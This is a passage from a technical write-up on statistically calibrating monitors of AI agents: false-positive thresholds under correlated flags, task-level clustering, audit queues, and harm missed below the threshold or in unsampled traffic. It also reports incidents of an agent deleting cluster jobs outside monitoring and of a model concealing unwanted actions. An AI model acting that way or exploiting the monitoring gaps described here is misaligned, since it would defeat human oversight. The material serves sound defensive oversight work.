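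The earlier cap of four flags per trajectory also gives a bound that doesn't depend on estimated cluster sizes, because the expected number of flags is at most four times the expected number of flagged trajectories. If one trajectory is flagged, the upper bound on the expected number of flagged trajectories is 4.7, so the bound on flags is 4 × 4.7, or 19, which is within the limit of 20. Without a cap, the team has to allow for the monitor flagging all 40 actions in a trajectory. Even if none of the 500 trajectories were flagged, the bound would then be 3.0 × 40, or 120 flags, which is 0.6% of actions.

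### Searching many thresholds on the same data

Each upper bound has a 5% chance of being too low at a threshold chosen in advance. But the team tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes. Running more tests ordinarily creates more chances for an error, and a standard remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 50 candidates, each bound would need 99.9% confidence. For a 1% target, the team would need 688 trajectories, even if none scored above the threshold.

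The search for a threshold doesn't need this correction if the team tests candidates from highest to lowest and stops at the first one that fails. The true rate rises as the threshold falls, so the team can end up with too low a threshold only if it accepts the first candidate whose true rate is above the target. Which candidate that is doesn't depend on the records, so the probability of accepting it is at most 5%, however many candidates are on the list.

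With an exact bound on flagged trajectories, the order in which candidate thresholds are tested makes no difference. Lowering the threshold never removes a flagged trajectory, so it never lowers the bound, and every candidate above a passing one also passes. A bound that uses an estimated design effect can fall when the threshold is lowered. For example, five flags in one trajectory give an estimated design effect of 5 and an upper bound of 23.7 expected flags. If a slightly lower threshold adds one flag in each of two other trajectories, the estimated design effect falls to 3.9 and the bound to 23.2.

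A bootstrap can produce similar reversals if the team draws new resampled sets for each candidate threshold. Some bounds will then be low by chance, and picking the lowest threshold that passes favours candidates with those bounds. Using the same resampled sets for all candidates avoids this problem, because lowering the threshold cannot reduce the share of flagged actions in any set. Stopping at the first failure also prevents the team from choosing a threshold below one that failed.

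Other choices made on the same records do reduce confidence. Suppose a team tries ten prompts for its monitor and sets a threshold for each on the same 500 trajectories. If each threshold has a 5% chance of being too low and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too low is 40%. Errors on shared trajectories are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. But a lower threshold catches more harmful trajectories, so a team that keeps the prompt with the best detection will tend to pick one whose threshold is too low.

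To allow for ten prompts, the team could limit each threshold's chance of error to 0.5%, but a 1% target would then require at least 528 trajectories, and the team has 500. It could also choose the prompt on one set of trajectories and the threshold on another, but half of them would be too few for a 1% target.

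## What changes when many trajectories attempt the same task?

So far, we have treated the 500 trajectories as independent. Suppose instead that a team recorded them by running its agent five times on each of 100 benchmark tasks. One task needs administrator commands, and the monitor flags all five of its runs and no others. The per-trajectory false-positive rate is still 5/500, or 1%, but how far the team can trust that figure depends on which tasks the agent will attempt in deployment.

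### The same tasks again, or new ones

If an agent runs the same 100 maintenance jobs every night, the one job that set off the monitor will keep doing so, and the flag rate will stay close to 1%. But if customers bring their own tasks, the 100 recorded tasks are only a sample, and the share of customer tasks that set off the monitor could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, at 95% confidence. Running each recorded task ten more times would barely narrow this range.

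Economists face the same choice when they decide whether to adjust standard errors for clustering. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the answer depends on how researchers drew the sample and on the population they want to describe, so the data alone can't settle it. Sampling justifies an adjustment when the population contains clusters missing from the sample. Adjusting just to be safe can make confidence intervals much too wide. In one of the paper's simulations, a random sample from ten million units included members of all 100 clusters in the population. The ordinary standard error of an estimated effect was 0.004 and gave accurate confidence intervals, while the cluster-robust one was 0.100.

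*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for language models, using 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. The simplest confidence interval treats a model's 495 runs as independent. This interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for performance on new problems, because runs of the same problem tended to succeed or fail together. It was about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on the same 99 problems, because it counted differences in difficulty as chance variation, even though those differences are fixed when the problems stay the same.

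Miller and Mustahsan et al. both treat benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population, which is appropriate for claims about new tasks. A team may need to treat some levels of its records as fixed and others as samples. For example, if its agent will keep working in the same 20 software repositories but on new bug reports, the repositories are fixed and the bug reports are a sample.

### The design effect with two levels

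Let ρ₁ be the correlation between two actions in the same trajectory, and ρ₂ the correlation between two actions in different trajectories of the same task. With m actions per trajectory and r trajectories per task, each action shares the correlation ρ₁ with m − 1 others and ρ₂ with m(r − 1) others. Adding up the covariances gives a design effect of

1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + m(r − 1)ρ₂.

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same formula for pupils in classrooms within schools.

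With m = 40, r = 5, ρ₁ = 0.1 and ρ₂ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 3.9 + 3.2 = 8.1. The correlation of 0.02 adds almost as much as the correlation of 0.1 because each action shares it with 160 others instead of 39. Both correlations are assumptions that a team would have to check in its own records. The table shows how informative different collections are for estimating an average over new tasks.

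| Collection | Actions | Design effect | Equivalent independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run each | 20,000 | 4.9 | 4,080 |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 20,000 | 8.1 | 2,470 |
| 20 tasks, 25 runs each | 20,000 | 24.1 | 830 |
| 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 80,000 | 20.1 | 3,980 |

Running 100 tasks 20 times each produces four times as many actions as running 500 tasks once, but those actions are equivalent to slightly fewer independent ones. However many times the agent repeats the 100 tasks, its actions are equivalent to at most 100/ρ₂, or 5,000, independent actions.

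If deployment repeats the same 100 tasks in the same proportions, the differences between tasks are no longer sampling error. They contribute mrρ₂ = 4.0 to the design effect, so removing them leaves 4.1. Clustering by trajectory and ignoring tasks gives 4.9, which is much too low for new tasks and slightly too high for repeated ones. If deployment instead draws on 200 recurring tasks and the records cover a random half of them, the task contribution is halved and the design effect is 6.1.

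As with trajectories, the team can find the design effect for new tasks without estimating either correlation. To do so, the team multiplies the variance of the 100 task averages by 200 and divides the result by the total variance.

As before, flags have their own design effect. If the five flagged trajectories have four flags each and belong to five different tasks, the design effect for the per-action rate is about 4. If all five belong to one task, the 20 flags form a single cluster and the design effect is about 20.

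### Task correlation in seven sets of agent records

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly outcomes agree across attempts at the same task. The paper studies a judge, a language model that reads a finished trajectory and estimates the probability that the agent completed its task. Software rejects the trajectories with the lowest scores as failures, and people review the rest. The method can also accept high-scoring trajectories automatically, but it accepted none at an error limit of 10%. The table describes the test sets. The correlation is between the outcomes, success or failure, of two attempts at the same task.

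| Records | Trajectories | Tasks | Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service dialogues with tools | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 257 |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 30 |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 91 |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 39 |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 38 |
| Code repair, OpenHands | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 459 |
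| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 21 |

The terminal sessions have a design effect of 17.6, so the 520 trajectories provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, or a little over two per task. The estimate of zero in the last row is too imprecise to tell us much, because it comes from seven tasks with three attempts at each and has a standard error of roughly 0.24.

### A bootstrap over tasks

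Gan and colleagues want a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of the rejected trajectories were really successes. Their method, TaskBoot, resamples tasks:

1. Fix 40 candidate thresholds at evenly spaced ranks of the judge's scores.
2. For each candidate, run a cluster bootstrap that draws whole tasks, and calculate the share of successes among the rejected trajectories in each draw.
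3. Accept the candidate if the 99.875th percentile of these shares is at most 10%.
4. Use the accepted candidate that rejects the most trajectories.

The percentile is so high because the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among 40 candidates, leaving 0.125% for each.

Gan and colleagues compare TaskBoot with four other rules. The naive rule applies an exact binomial bound as if all trajectories were independent. The design-effect rule divides the number of trajectories by the design effect before applying that bound. A third rule keeps one random trajectory from each task, and a fourth applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds averages of values within a fixed range, to the tasks' error rates. At the 10% limit, only TaskBoot and the naive rule rejected anything automatically in any of the seven sets. The table gives the share each rejected. The first five sets used a fine-tuned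 judge, and code repair used one that was not fine-tuned.

| Records | Naive rule | TaskBoot |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service dialogues with tools | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Terminal sessions | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Live websites | 46.5% | 56.0% |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 85.9% | 78.9% |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Code repair, OpenHands | 0% | 0% |
| Code repair, several languages | 0% | 61.9% |

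A minimum sample size explains most of the zeros for the other rules. With a 0.125% chance of error allowed per candidate, an exact bound of 10% requires at least 64 independent rejections without a mistake. Four of the sets have fewer than 64 tasks, so one trajectory per task is not enough even with a perfect judge. Their effective sample sizes are also below 64, so the design-effect rule cannot reach the bound either. Hoeffding's inequality needs even more data. It adds 32 percentage points to the measured error rate with 32 tasks, and needs at least 335 tasks to add less than ten.

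Part of this difficulty comes from the division among 40 candidates. If the team instead tested candidates in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure, the minimum would fall from 64 rejections to 29. The first candidate in that order would have to reject trajectories from at least 29 tasks. The design-effect rule may also be stricter than necessary, because it uses the correlation between outcomes, and a judge's mistakes could cluster less than the outcomes do.

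### How strong is the evidence for TaskBoot?

On the live websites, TaskBoot rejected more trajectories than the naive rule, and with seven code-repair tasks it rejected 13 of 21 where the naive rule rejected none. This is unexpected, because a method that allows for positive correlation should usually be stricter, and so reject fewer trajectories, than one that ignores it. TaskBoot probably rejected more because it uses a percentile bootstrap, which is too lenient when errors are rare, while the naive rule uses an exact bound. If those 13 rejections contained no errors, TaskBoot's bound would be zero, but the exact 95% bound would be 21%, even with independent trajectories and only one candidate threshold. Gan and colleagues set the seven-task result aside because their simulations didn't cover sets with fewer than 20 tasks.

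Gan and colleagues base their case against the naive rule mainly on one set, the simple web tasks with weak agents. With a 20% error limit, the naive rule rejected 98% of the trajectories in this set. They then drew new samples of 32 tasks from the same records, and the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the samples, compared with the 5% the rule was supposed to allow. With a 10% limit, 6.9% of the samples exceeded the limit. For the other sets, this share was never above 3.2%.

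However, this audit measures how much the error rate varies around its observed value, not how often the true error rate exceeds the limit. Only 16% of attempts in this set were successes, so rejecting almost everything gives an error rate of 14% to 16% even if the judge is useless. With a design effect of 13, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, so roughly a fifth of the resampled sets should exceed 20% by chance, even if the true error rate equals the observed one. The 17.5% figure is therefore not the rule's failure rate. The naive rule did give too strong a guarantee here, because a 95% upper bound that allows for clustering would be around 25%.

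The audit also favours TaskBoot because TaskBoot accepts a threshold only if almost none of the resampled sets exceed the limit, so the threshold will pass an audit that uses the same records and tolerates 5%.

To measure the true error rate, Gan and colleagues simulated records with 20 to 500 tasks and three strengths of correlation. They ran each rule 300 times per combination and checked the chosen thresholds on 150,000 new trajectories. TaskBoot exceeded its limit in at most 1% of trials, while the naive rule's failure rate rounded to zero in every combination. In three further simulations designed to break the naive rule, it failed in at most 0.3% of trials. Gan and colleagues suggest that dividing the 5% among 40 candidates makes the naive rule conservative enough to offset the clustering. With only 20 tasks, TaskBoot rejected three to nine percentage points more trajectories than the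 naive rule, but from 50 tasks upwards the two rejected nearly the same share.

The simulations used 800 draws per candidate, and 0.125% of 800 is one draw, so the 99.875th percentile depends on the highest one or two values. Suppose the true share of draws that exceed the limit is 0.3%, more than twice the permitted share. A rule that allows one such draw in 800 would still accept the candidate about 31% of the time. Using 40,000 draws would base the percentile on about 50 values and take little extra computation, but it wouldn't make up for a shortage of tasks.

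The best evidence for TaskBoot comes from tasks that weren't used to choose the threshold. At the 10% limit, the measured error rates on these tasks were between 0.8% and 3.7%, and at the 20% limit the highest was 11.6%. These rates are so far below the limits that they can't show whether TaskBoot's confidence level is accurate.

### From a judge's errors to false positives

TaskBoot limits the share of automatic decisions that are wrong. That share depends on how often agents succeed, as the weak web agents showed, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A team could still use the same procedure on benign records by dividing the number of flagged trajectories by the total number of trajectories.

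At audit targets, though, the bootstrap is unreliable because flags are so rare. Suppose there are 100 tasks with five runs each, the target is 1% of trajectories, and flags affect either every run of a task or none. A single flagged task in the records makes a threshold fail, because some resampled sets will include it several times. If no tasks are flagged, the bound is zero and the threshold passes. But if slightly more than 1% of tasks in the wider population would be flagged at that threshold, 100 recorded tasks will include none of them about 37% of the time. TaskBoot's actual confidence would then be about 63%, not the nominal 95%.

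The exact order-statistic rule avoids this problem if the team applies it to one run per task, but a 1% target then requires at least 299 tasks. The 500 trajectories were enough when they were independent, but here they cover only 100 tasks.

### One run per task, or equal weight for each task

Conformal methods can also treat the task as the unit, with a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, study data with several observations on each person, such as a patient. They distinguish predicting an observation on a new patient from predicting another observation on a patient already in the data. For an agent, each task corresponds to a patient, and the highest score in each run is one observation.

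For new tasks, the paper's simplest method draws one run at random from each recorded task and discards the others. This leaves 100 maxima, one per task, which are exchangeable with the maximum from a run of a new task, so the usual conformal rule applies. The method is valid but wastes data, and a second random draw could give a noticeably different threshold.

Lee and colleagues keep all the runs and give each task the same total weight. The earlier rule for the flagged share of a trajectory's actions then applies to the flagged share of a task's runs. With G tasks, the sum of these shares, plus 1, must be at most α(G + 1). The guarantee for any one run also requires a task's runs to be exchangeable, which is reasonable if the same agent makes them under the same conditions.

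Dunn and colleagues also propose three closely related methods. The first averages the flagged shares without adding 1, which they show to be valid only as the number of groups grows. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the equal-weight rule at a slightly higher target. With 100 tasks and a nominal target of 1%, it guarantees an error rate of at most 1.98%. The second method repeats the random draw many times and combines the results. Dunn and colleagues could prove only that its error rate is at most twice the target, but Lee and colleagues remove the factor of two by showing that the method is the equal-weight rule applied to resampled runs. The third sets one limit within each group and another across groups, each with half the permitted error. For a 1% target, it would need at least 199 tasks with at least 199 runs each.

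Lee and colleagues compared four of these methods in simulations where 20% of new observations should have exceeded the limit. The table gives the average share that actually exceeded it.

| Method | 10 calibration groups of two | 50 calibration groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each group | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Average without adding 1 | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| One random draw per group | 18.2% | 19.5% |
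| Separate limits within and across groups | 10.6% | 3.7% |

The random draw came closest to 20% without exceeding it, but its rate varied more between trials. With 50 groups, the standard deviation was about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for equal weights.

For 100 tasks with five runs each and a 1% target, the equal-weight rule allows no flags among the 500 runs, because one flagged run would add 0.2 to a total that cannot exceed 0.01. The threshold is therefore the highest of the 500 maxima. The random draw also allows no flags, but only among the 100 runs it keeps, so its threshold is usually lower. With 1,000 tasks, the equal-weight rule allows 45 flagged runs out of 5,000, close to the 50 that the plain quantile would allow. The random draw allows nine out of 1,000.

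### When the team has already seen a few runs of the task

A customer might start using an agent for a new recurring job, and the team might have two harmless runs of it before the third. Neither method above can use those two runs, but the method in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) can. The tasks aren't exchangeable as they stand, because the new task has two runs by the team's choice while the recorded tasks have five. The method therefore picks one recorded task at random, assigns its number of runs to the new task and removes the picked task from the calibration set. The new task then counts as having five runs, three of which the team hasn't seen yet.

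The monitor can use some of the early runs to adjust the score itself. For example, if a job always needs administrator commands, the monitor could score each run by its distance from the first one. As a precaution, unseen runs count as infinitely high scores, while seen runs keep their actual scores. With two early runs, one of them used for the adjustment, the minimum number of recorded tasks for a 1% target falls from 99 to 75.

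Mallick and colleagues assume that the number of runs in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. This assumption can fail for agent records. A team that reruns a task whenever the agent fails will have more runs of difficult tasks, and those tasks may also have the most retry loops and the highest scores.

Once a task has enough runs, the team can give it a separate threshold. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) sets separate thresholds for robot tasks because a shared threshold offers too little protection on tasks with many violations. Each task needs at least 19 runs for a 5% limit, and the paper's 375 calibration runs provide about 38 for each of ten tasks. For a 1% limit, each task would need 99 runs, so 100 nightly maintenance jobs would need 9,900. An agent that performs every job each night would produce those in 99 nights, provided that neither the agent nor the jobs changed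 during that time.

### Splitting the records by task

A team usually needs separate records for developing its monitor, choosing the threshold and testing the result. Suppose a developer rewrites the monitor's prompt until it stops flagging the malware-scanner task. If the calibration set contains other runs of that task, they will also score low, and the threshold will be too low for security tasks the developer never saw. If the test set also contains runs of that task, the test won't reveal the problem.

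*CORA* (2026), which sets limits on risky actions by agents that operate phone apps, avoids this by keeping all steps from episodes with the same task template and environment seed in the same part of the data. Splitting at random by action, or even by trajectory, would put near-copies of the same episode on both sides of the split.

The right split again depends on deployment. If an agent repeats 100 known jobs, holding out whole jobs would test the monitor on new jobs, which won't occur in deployment. The team should instead hold out some runs of every job, preferably the latest ones.

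A split by task doesn't guarantee that the measured rate will match the target. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) calibrated an uncertainty score for robots on some tasks in a benchmark suite and tested it on others. With a 10% target, 15.6% of scores exceeded the threshold in ordinary runs. The rate rose to 33.3% when the robot used the score to decide when to replan, because it then replanned most often in the situations with the highest scores. The increase appeared within every task, so the paper attributes it to this feedback and not to a different mix of tasks. The feedback doesn't explain the gap between 10% and 15.6% in ordinary runs, but differences between tasks could produce a gap that large if the calibration set contained few tasks.

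### More tasks or more repeats

If the target population is new tasks, adding a new task is more useful than repeating an old one, but it may also take more work. Someone has to write each new task, build an environment for it and check that a harmless solution exists, while a repeat needs only computing time and a review of the run.

Let a be the cost of preparing a task, b the cost of a run and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same task. With G tasks and R runs of each, the total cost is G(a + Rb), and the variance of the average over all runs is

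(σ²/G) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/R],

where σ² is the variance of a single run. For a fixed budget, the team should choose the R that makes the product of cost and variance as small as possible. Multiplying out (a + Rb)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/R] gives two terms that don't depend on R, plus Rbρ and a(1 − ρ)/R. The sum of these last two is smallest when they are equal, so

R = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Zhou and colleagues give the same result in different notation. If a task costs ten times as much as a run and ρ is 0.4, the formula gives √15, or about four runs per task. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 1,400 runs would buy.

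| Runs per task | Tasks | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 117 | 233 | 167 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 182 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 | 152 |
| 20 | 47 | 933 | 109 |

Anything from two to ten runs per task would do fairly well, so the team doesn't need a precise value of ρ. But if the correlation is as strong as ρ = 0.9, the best number is one run per task. Flags triggered by something the task itself requires, such as administrator commands, could well be this strongly correlated. For records of real use, the tasks are already written, so preparing them takes almost no work (a is close to zero) and the team should take one run from each of as many tasks as possible.

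Zhou and colleagues found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 among runs of the same programming problem. On average, 80% of problems had five successes or five failures in five runs. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for new problems by at most 14%. They still recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot study, because a team with one run per task can't estimate the correlation.

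The formula optimises the precision of an average, but a threshold's guarantees require a minimum number of tasks. For a 1% target, the order-statistic rule needs 299 tasks. Running each of them once costs as much as 3,289 runs at the same prices. With four runs per task, the same budget would cover only 234 tasks, which is too few for any finite threshold.

Repeated runs should be planned in advance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between coding tasks and repeated runs. It chooses every run before seeing any outcome, and averages within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose a team instead runs 100 tasks once, sees one flag and runs only that task nine more times. If the monitor flags all ten runs, pooling them with the other 99 gives a false-positive rate of 9%, although only one task in 100 is affected. Averaging within tasks first brings the rate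 back to 1%. But this averaging doesn't help if the original flag was a rare accident and the nine repeats are clean. The estimate then falls to 0.1%, which is too low because the team rechecked the task that happened to produce a flag but none of the others that could have.

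## What does correlation do to the audit workload?

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 benign trajectories a day, each with 40 actions, and the monitor flags 0.1% of those 40,000 actions. Reviewers should expect an average of 40 flags a day whether or not the flags cluster. But if correlation makes them cluster, the daily count varies more and the flags are concentrated in fewer trajectories.

### Quiet days and busy days

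The standard deviation of the daily count is √(40D), where D is the design effect, which depends on the cluster sizes. The table compares four patterns, and its fourth column uses a normal approximation to estimate how many flags reviewers must be able to handle to keep up on 95% of days.

| Pattern of flags | Design effect | Standard deviation | Capacity for 95% of days | Flagged trajectories per day |
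|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 6.3 | 50 | 39 |
| Four in each flagged trajectory | 4 | 12.6 | 61 | 10 |
| Geometric sizes with mean four | 7 | 16.7 | 68 | 10 |
| One flag in four out of five, 16 in the fifth | 13 | 22.8 | 78 | 10 |

The approximation works well for clusters of exactly four, where the exact capacity is 60. It is too low for the last pattern, where the exact capacity is 84. In that pattern, reviewers see an average of two loops of 16 flags a day, but five or more on about one day in 20.

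Reviewers need less spare capacity if they can carry unread flags over to the next day, though some flags then wait for days. With a design effect of 4, capacity for 335 flags a week, or 48 a day, is enough in 95% of weeks.

Shared tasks make the daily load more uneven. Suppose each day's 1,000 trajectories are five runs of each of 200 new tasks, and the monitor flags either every run of a task or none. The average of ten flagged trajectories a day then comes from an average of two tasks. About 14% of days have no flags, and about one day in 20 has 100 or more. If the agent instead repeats the same 200 tasks every day, the load hardly varies.

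### Reading flags or reading trajectories

A reviewer who reads every flagged trajectory in full has about 1,570 actions to read each day if flags are independent, but 400 if they come in groups of four. Correlation therefore reduces the work for reviewers who read whole trajectories. For reviewers who judge single actions, the average workload stays the same, but there is more to review on busy days.

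When flags come in clusters of four, reading whole trajectories saves time if reading one trajectory takes less than four times as long as reviewing one flag. The difference may be small in practice, because a reviewer usually needs to read some surrounding actions to judge a flag, and four flags in one trajectory share much of that context. Reading whole trajectories saves almost no time when flags are independent.

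Published accounts of agent monitoring mostly count trajectories or larger units. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers read roughly 30 summaries a week in the pipeline the company described in April 2026. A third-party commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives a later figure of about 50 trajectories a week, after an automated filter removes false positives. The load didn't necessarily grow, because one summary may cover several trajectories. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring to most other internal agent use, so the load may have changed since.

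*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Uber that processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day and sends suspicious ones to analysts. The analysts labelled 49% of these alerts as false positives, mostly in complex sessions such as analyses of large codebases. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts, so this share can't be converted into a false-positive rate.

Uber's analysts soon received more alerts about exposed passwords and keys than they could review, and the company added an automatic check that blocks prompts containing such credentials. The check made 206 correct detections and six false ones, counted by unique credential. A key pasted into 50 prompts would presumably count once, so the figures don't show how often the check interrupted people.

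Cloud operators have long grouped alerts, though usually by time. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that cut a gaming platform's alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, then clustered the important ones within each one-minute window. For agents, such windows would merge the flags from a fast retry loop into one item, but they would split a trajectory that lasted for hours and could mix flags from unrelated agents. It is more natural to group flags by trajectory and task identifiers.

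### Three audit rules

If reviewers open every flagged action, the team needs to limit the pooled per-action flag rate. A rate of 0.1% meets a budget of 40 flags a day only on average. To stay within 40 flags on 95% of days, the team would have to lower the rate to 0.078% if flags are independent, or to 0.062% if they come in groups of four. Clustering therefore requires a higher threshold even when the team knows its false-positive rate exactly.

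If reviewers open each flagged trajectory once, the team should calibrate the per-trajectory rate instead, using the highest score in each trajectory. At a rate of 1%, the monitor flags ten trajectories a day on average, and capacity for 15 is enough on 95% of days. A team that assumed independence would expect 39 a day. With enough reviewers for 39, it could lower the threshold until the monitor flagged 3.9% of benign trajectories. Under the earlier assumptions about scores, in which the highest score in a harmful trajectory averages 80, this would raise the share of harmful trajectories caught from 69% to 88%.

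A reviewer who opens each trajectory only once can miss harm if the agent is still working. For example, a reviewer who clears a trajectory after a harmless flag at step 5 won't see a harmful action at step 30. The software can avoid this by waiting until the trajectory ends, or by reopening it when a later action scores higher.

The team could also fix the number of reviews, for example by reading the ten trajectories with the highest peak scores each day. According to Pramod and colleagues, a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues used a similar budget, allowing human review of 2% of trajectories. The budget covers both harmful and benign trajectories, but when harm is rare, reading ten in 1,000 gives a per-trajectory false-positive rate of about 1%. The team can achieve this rate without calibration records.

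However, the effective threshold changes from day to day. With the exponential tail from the earlier examples, the threshold averages about 75 with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A harmful trajectory that peaks at 76 would miss the top ten on about 30% of days, because at least ten benign trajectories would score higher. The team also has to wait until the end of the day to rank the trajectories.

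Correlated runs of one task can crowd other tasks out of the audit. If a customer runs a malware-scanner job 20 times in one day and every run peaks at 90, those runs could take all ten places. Limiting each task to one or two places would prevent this, but a harmful run of that job could then go unread among the harmless ones.

Tied scores affect the rules differently. Pramod and colleagues point out that if 2% of benign trajectories receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 2%, which is 20 trajectories a day here. A fixed limit of ten a day halves that load, but the ten are chosen at random from the tied trajectories, so a harmful trajectory with the top score has only about an even chance of reaching a reviewer.

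### When the queue is full

Suppose reviewers can read 40 flags a day, which is also the average number raised, and the software drops the rest at random. Reviewers can't use spare time on quiet days to read flags dropped on busy ones. The software then drops about 6% of all flags if they are independent, 12.5% if they come in fours, and about 17% if the design effect is 7. If flags come in fours, raising capacity to 60 a day would reduce the loss to about 1%.

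Some of the dropped flags may be on harmful trajectories. With clusters of four and capacity for 40 flags, a harmful trajectory with a single flag would go unread about 10% of the time. If a monitor flags 70% of harmful trajectories, once each, reviewers would then see only 63% of them.

Changing the order of the queue can prevent most of this loss. The software could show the highest-scoring flag from each trajectory first, and the other flags only after every flagged trajectory has had one review. With an average of ten flagged trajectories a day, these top flags would almost never fill 40 places. Reordering wouldn't help if flags were independent, because nearly every flag would be the only one in its trajectory.

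Automated filters between the monitor and the reviewers can also drop real flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person. In tests of Uber's system, removing the initial screening stage raised the share of attacks detected from 67% to 81%, but added two false positives in 260 benign tasks.

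*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured a similar loss when a gate chose which actions a language model would audit. Compared with auditing every action, the gate reduced audit calls per run by about 71% and the false-positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9%, but it also reduced detection from 81.5% to 72.8%. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gated version audited the relevant actions, but its verdicts were milder or too few to flag the run.

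### Returning audit labels to the calibration set

Reviewers' verdicts can later serve as labels for calibration, but labels from the same trajectory aren't independent. A reviewer who misunderstands what the agent was doing may mislabel all four flags in a trajectory. Suppose reviewers check 40 flags, four from each of ten trajectories, and mark only the four from one trajectory as harmful. The 95% interval for the share of alarms that are real is 3% to 24% if the 40 labels are treated as independent, but 0.3% to 45% if each trajectory counts as one observation.

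The team should store each label with its trajectory and task identifiers. Without them, it can't calculate a cluster-robust standard error or resample whole tasks, and it may put runs of the same task in both the calibration set and the test set.

Adding reviewed trajectories to the calibration set can distort it even when their labels are correct, because reviewers see only the trajectories with the highest scores. Suppose the team adds a month's 300 false positives to its original 500 trajectories. Trajectories that peak above 75 make up 1% of benign traffic but 38% of the enlarged set. If the team then set the threshold so that 1% of the enlarged set exceeded it, the threshold would rise from 75 to about 93, and the monitor would catch 9% of harmful trajectories instead of 69%.

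To avoid this, the team could weight each trajectory by the inverse of its chance of entering the set, or add only trajectories it selected at random without regard to score. Either way, the team should record why a reviewer opened each trajectory.

### Harm below the threshold

Auditing flagged trajectories shows how many alarms were real, but not how many harmful trajectories the monitor missed. If reviewers confirm two harmful trajectories a day, the agent may have produced two or 20, and the flagged records could look the same either way.

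To estimate the share of harmful trajectories the monitor misses, reviewers also have to read some unflagged ones. Suppose they read ten a day, chosen at random, and find no harm in 300 of them after a month. If those trajectories are independent, then at 95% confidence up to 1% of unflagged trajectories, or nearly ten a day, could still be harmful. The monitor could therefore be missing anywhere from none to 83% of harmful trajectories.

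Reviewers could concentrate on trajectories that peak just below the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about scores, 93% of missed harmful trajectories would peak between 60 and 75. But a monitor that doesn't recognise a kind of harm may give it a very low score, so the team should also sample trajectories with lower peaks.

Some incidents at Anthropic were not flagged promptly. The commentary on its August report describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a computing cluster while working outside the monitoring system, and staff noticed only because of the deletions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a later search that selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. That search uncovered a January incident only in August.

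Reviewers also can't learn about harm in traffic that the monitor never reads. Sampling rates in the August commentary range from every completion in one category to 0.02% in another. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the software samples calls independently at that rate, the monitor has only a 0.8% chance of reading at least one of four suspicious calls in a trajectory. At 25%, the rate for consequential tool calls by common coding agents, the chance is 68%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers don't disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor.

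A low rate of detected harm therefore doesn't establish a low rate of harm. In its April risk update, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview was dishonest about certain unwanted actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions. That figure comes from the company's automated monitoring, so it excludes any concealment the monitoring missed.

A team can also plant synthetic attacks and count how many reach a reviewer, which tests the monitor, the filters and the queue together. The result applies to real attacks only if the planted ones resemble them. Variants of one attack are also correlated. Suppose a team plants 20 variants of each of five attacks, and reviewers see every variant of four attacks and none of the fifth. If the 100 trials were independent, the 80% detection rate would have a 95% lower bound of about 72%. If each attack counts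 as one trial instead, the lower bound is 34%.
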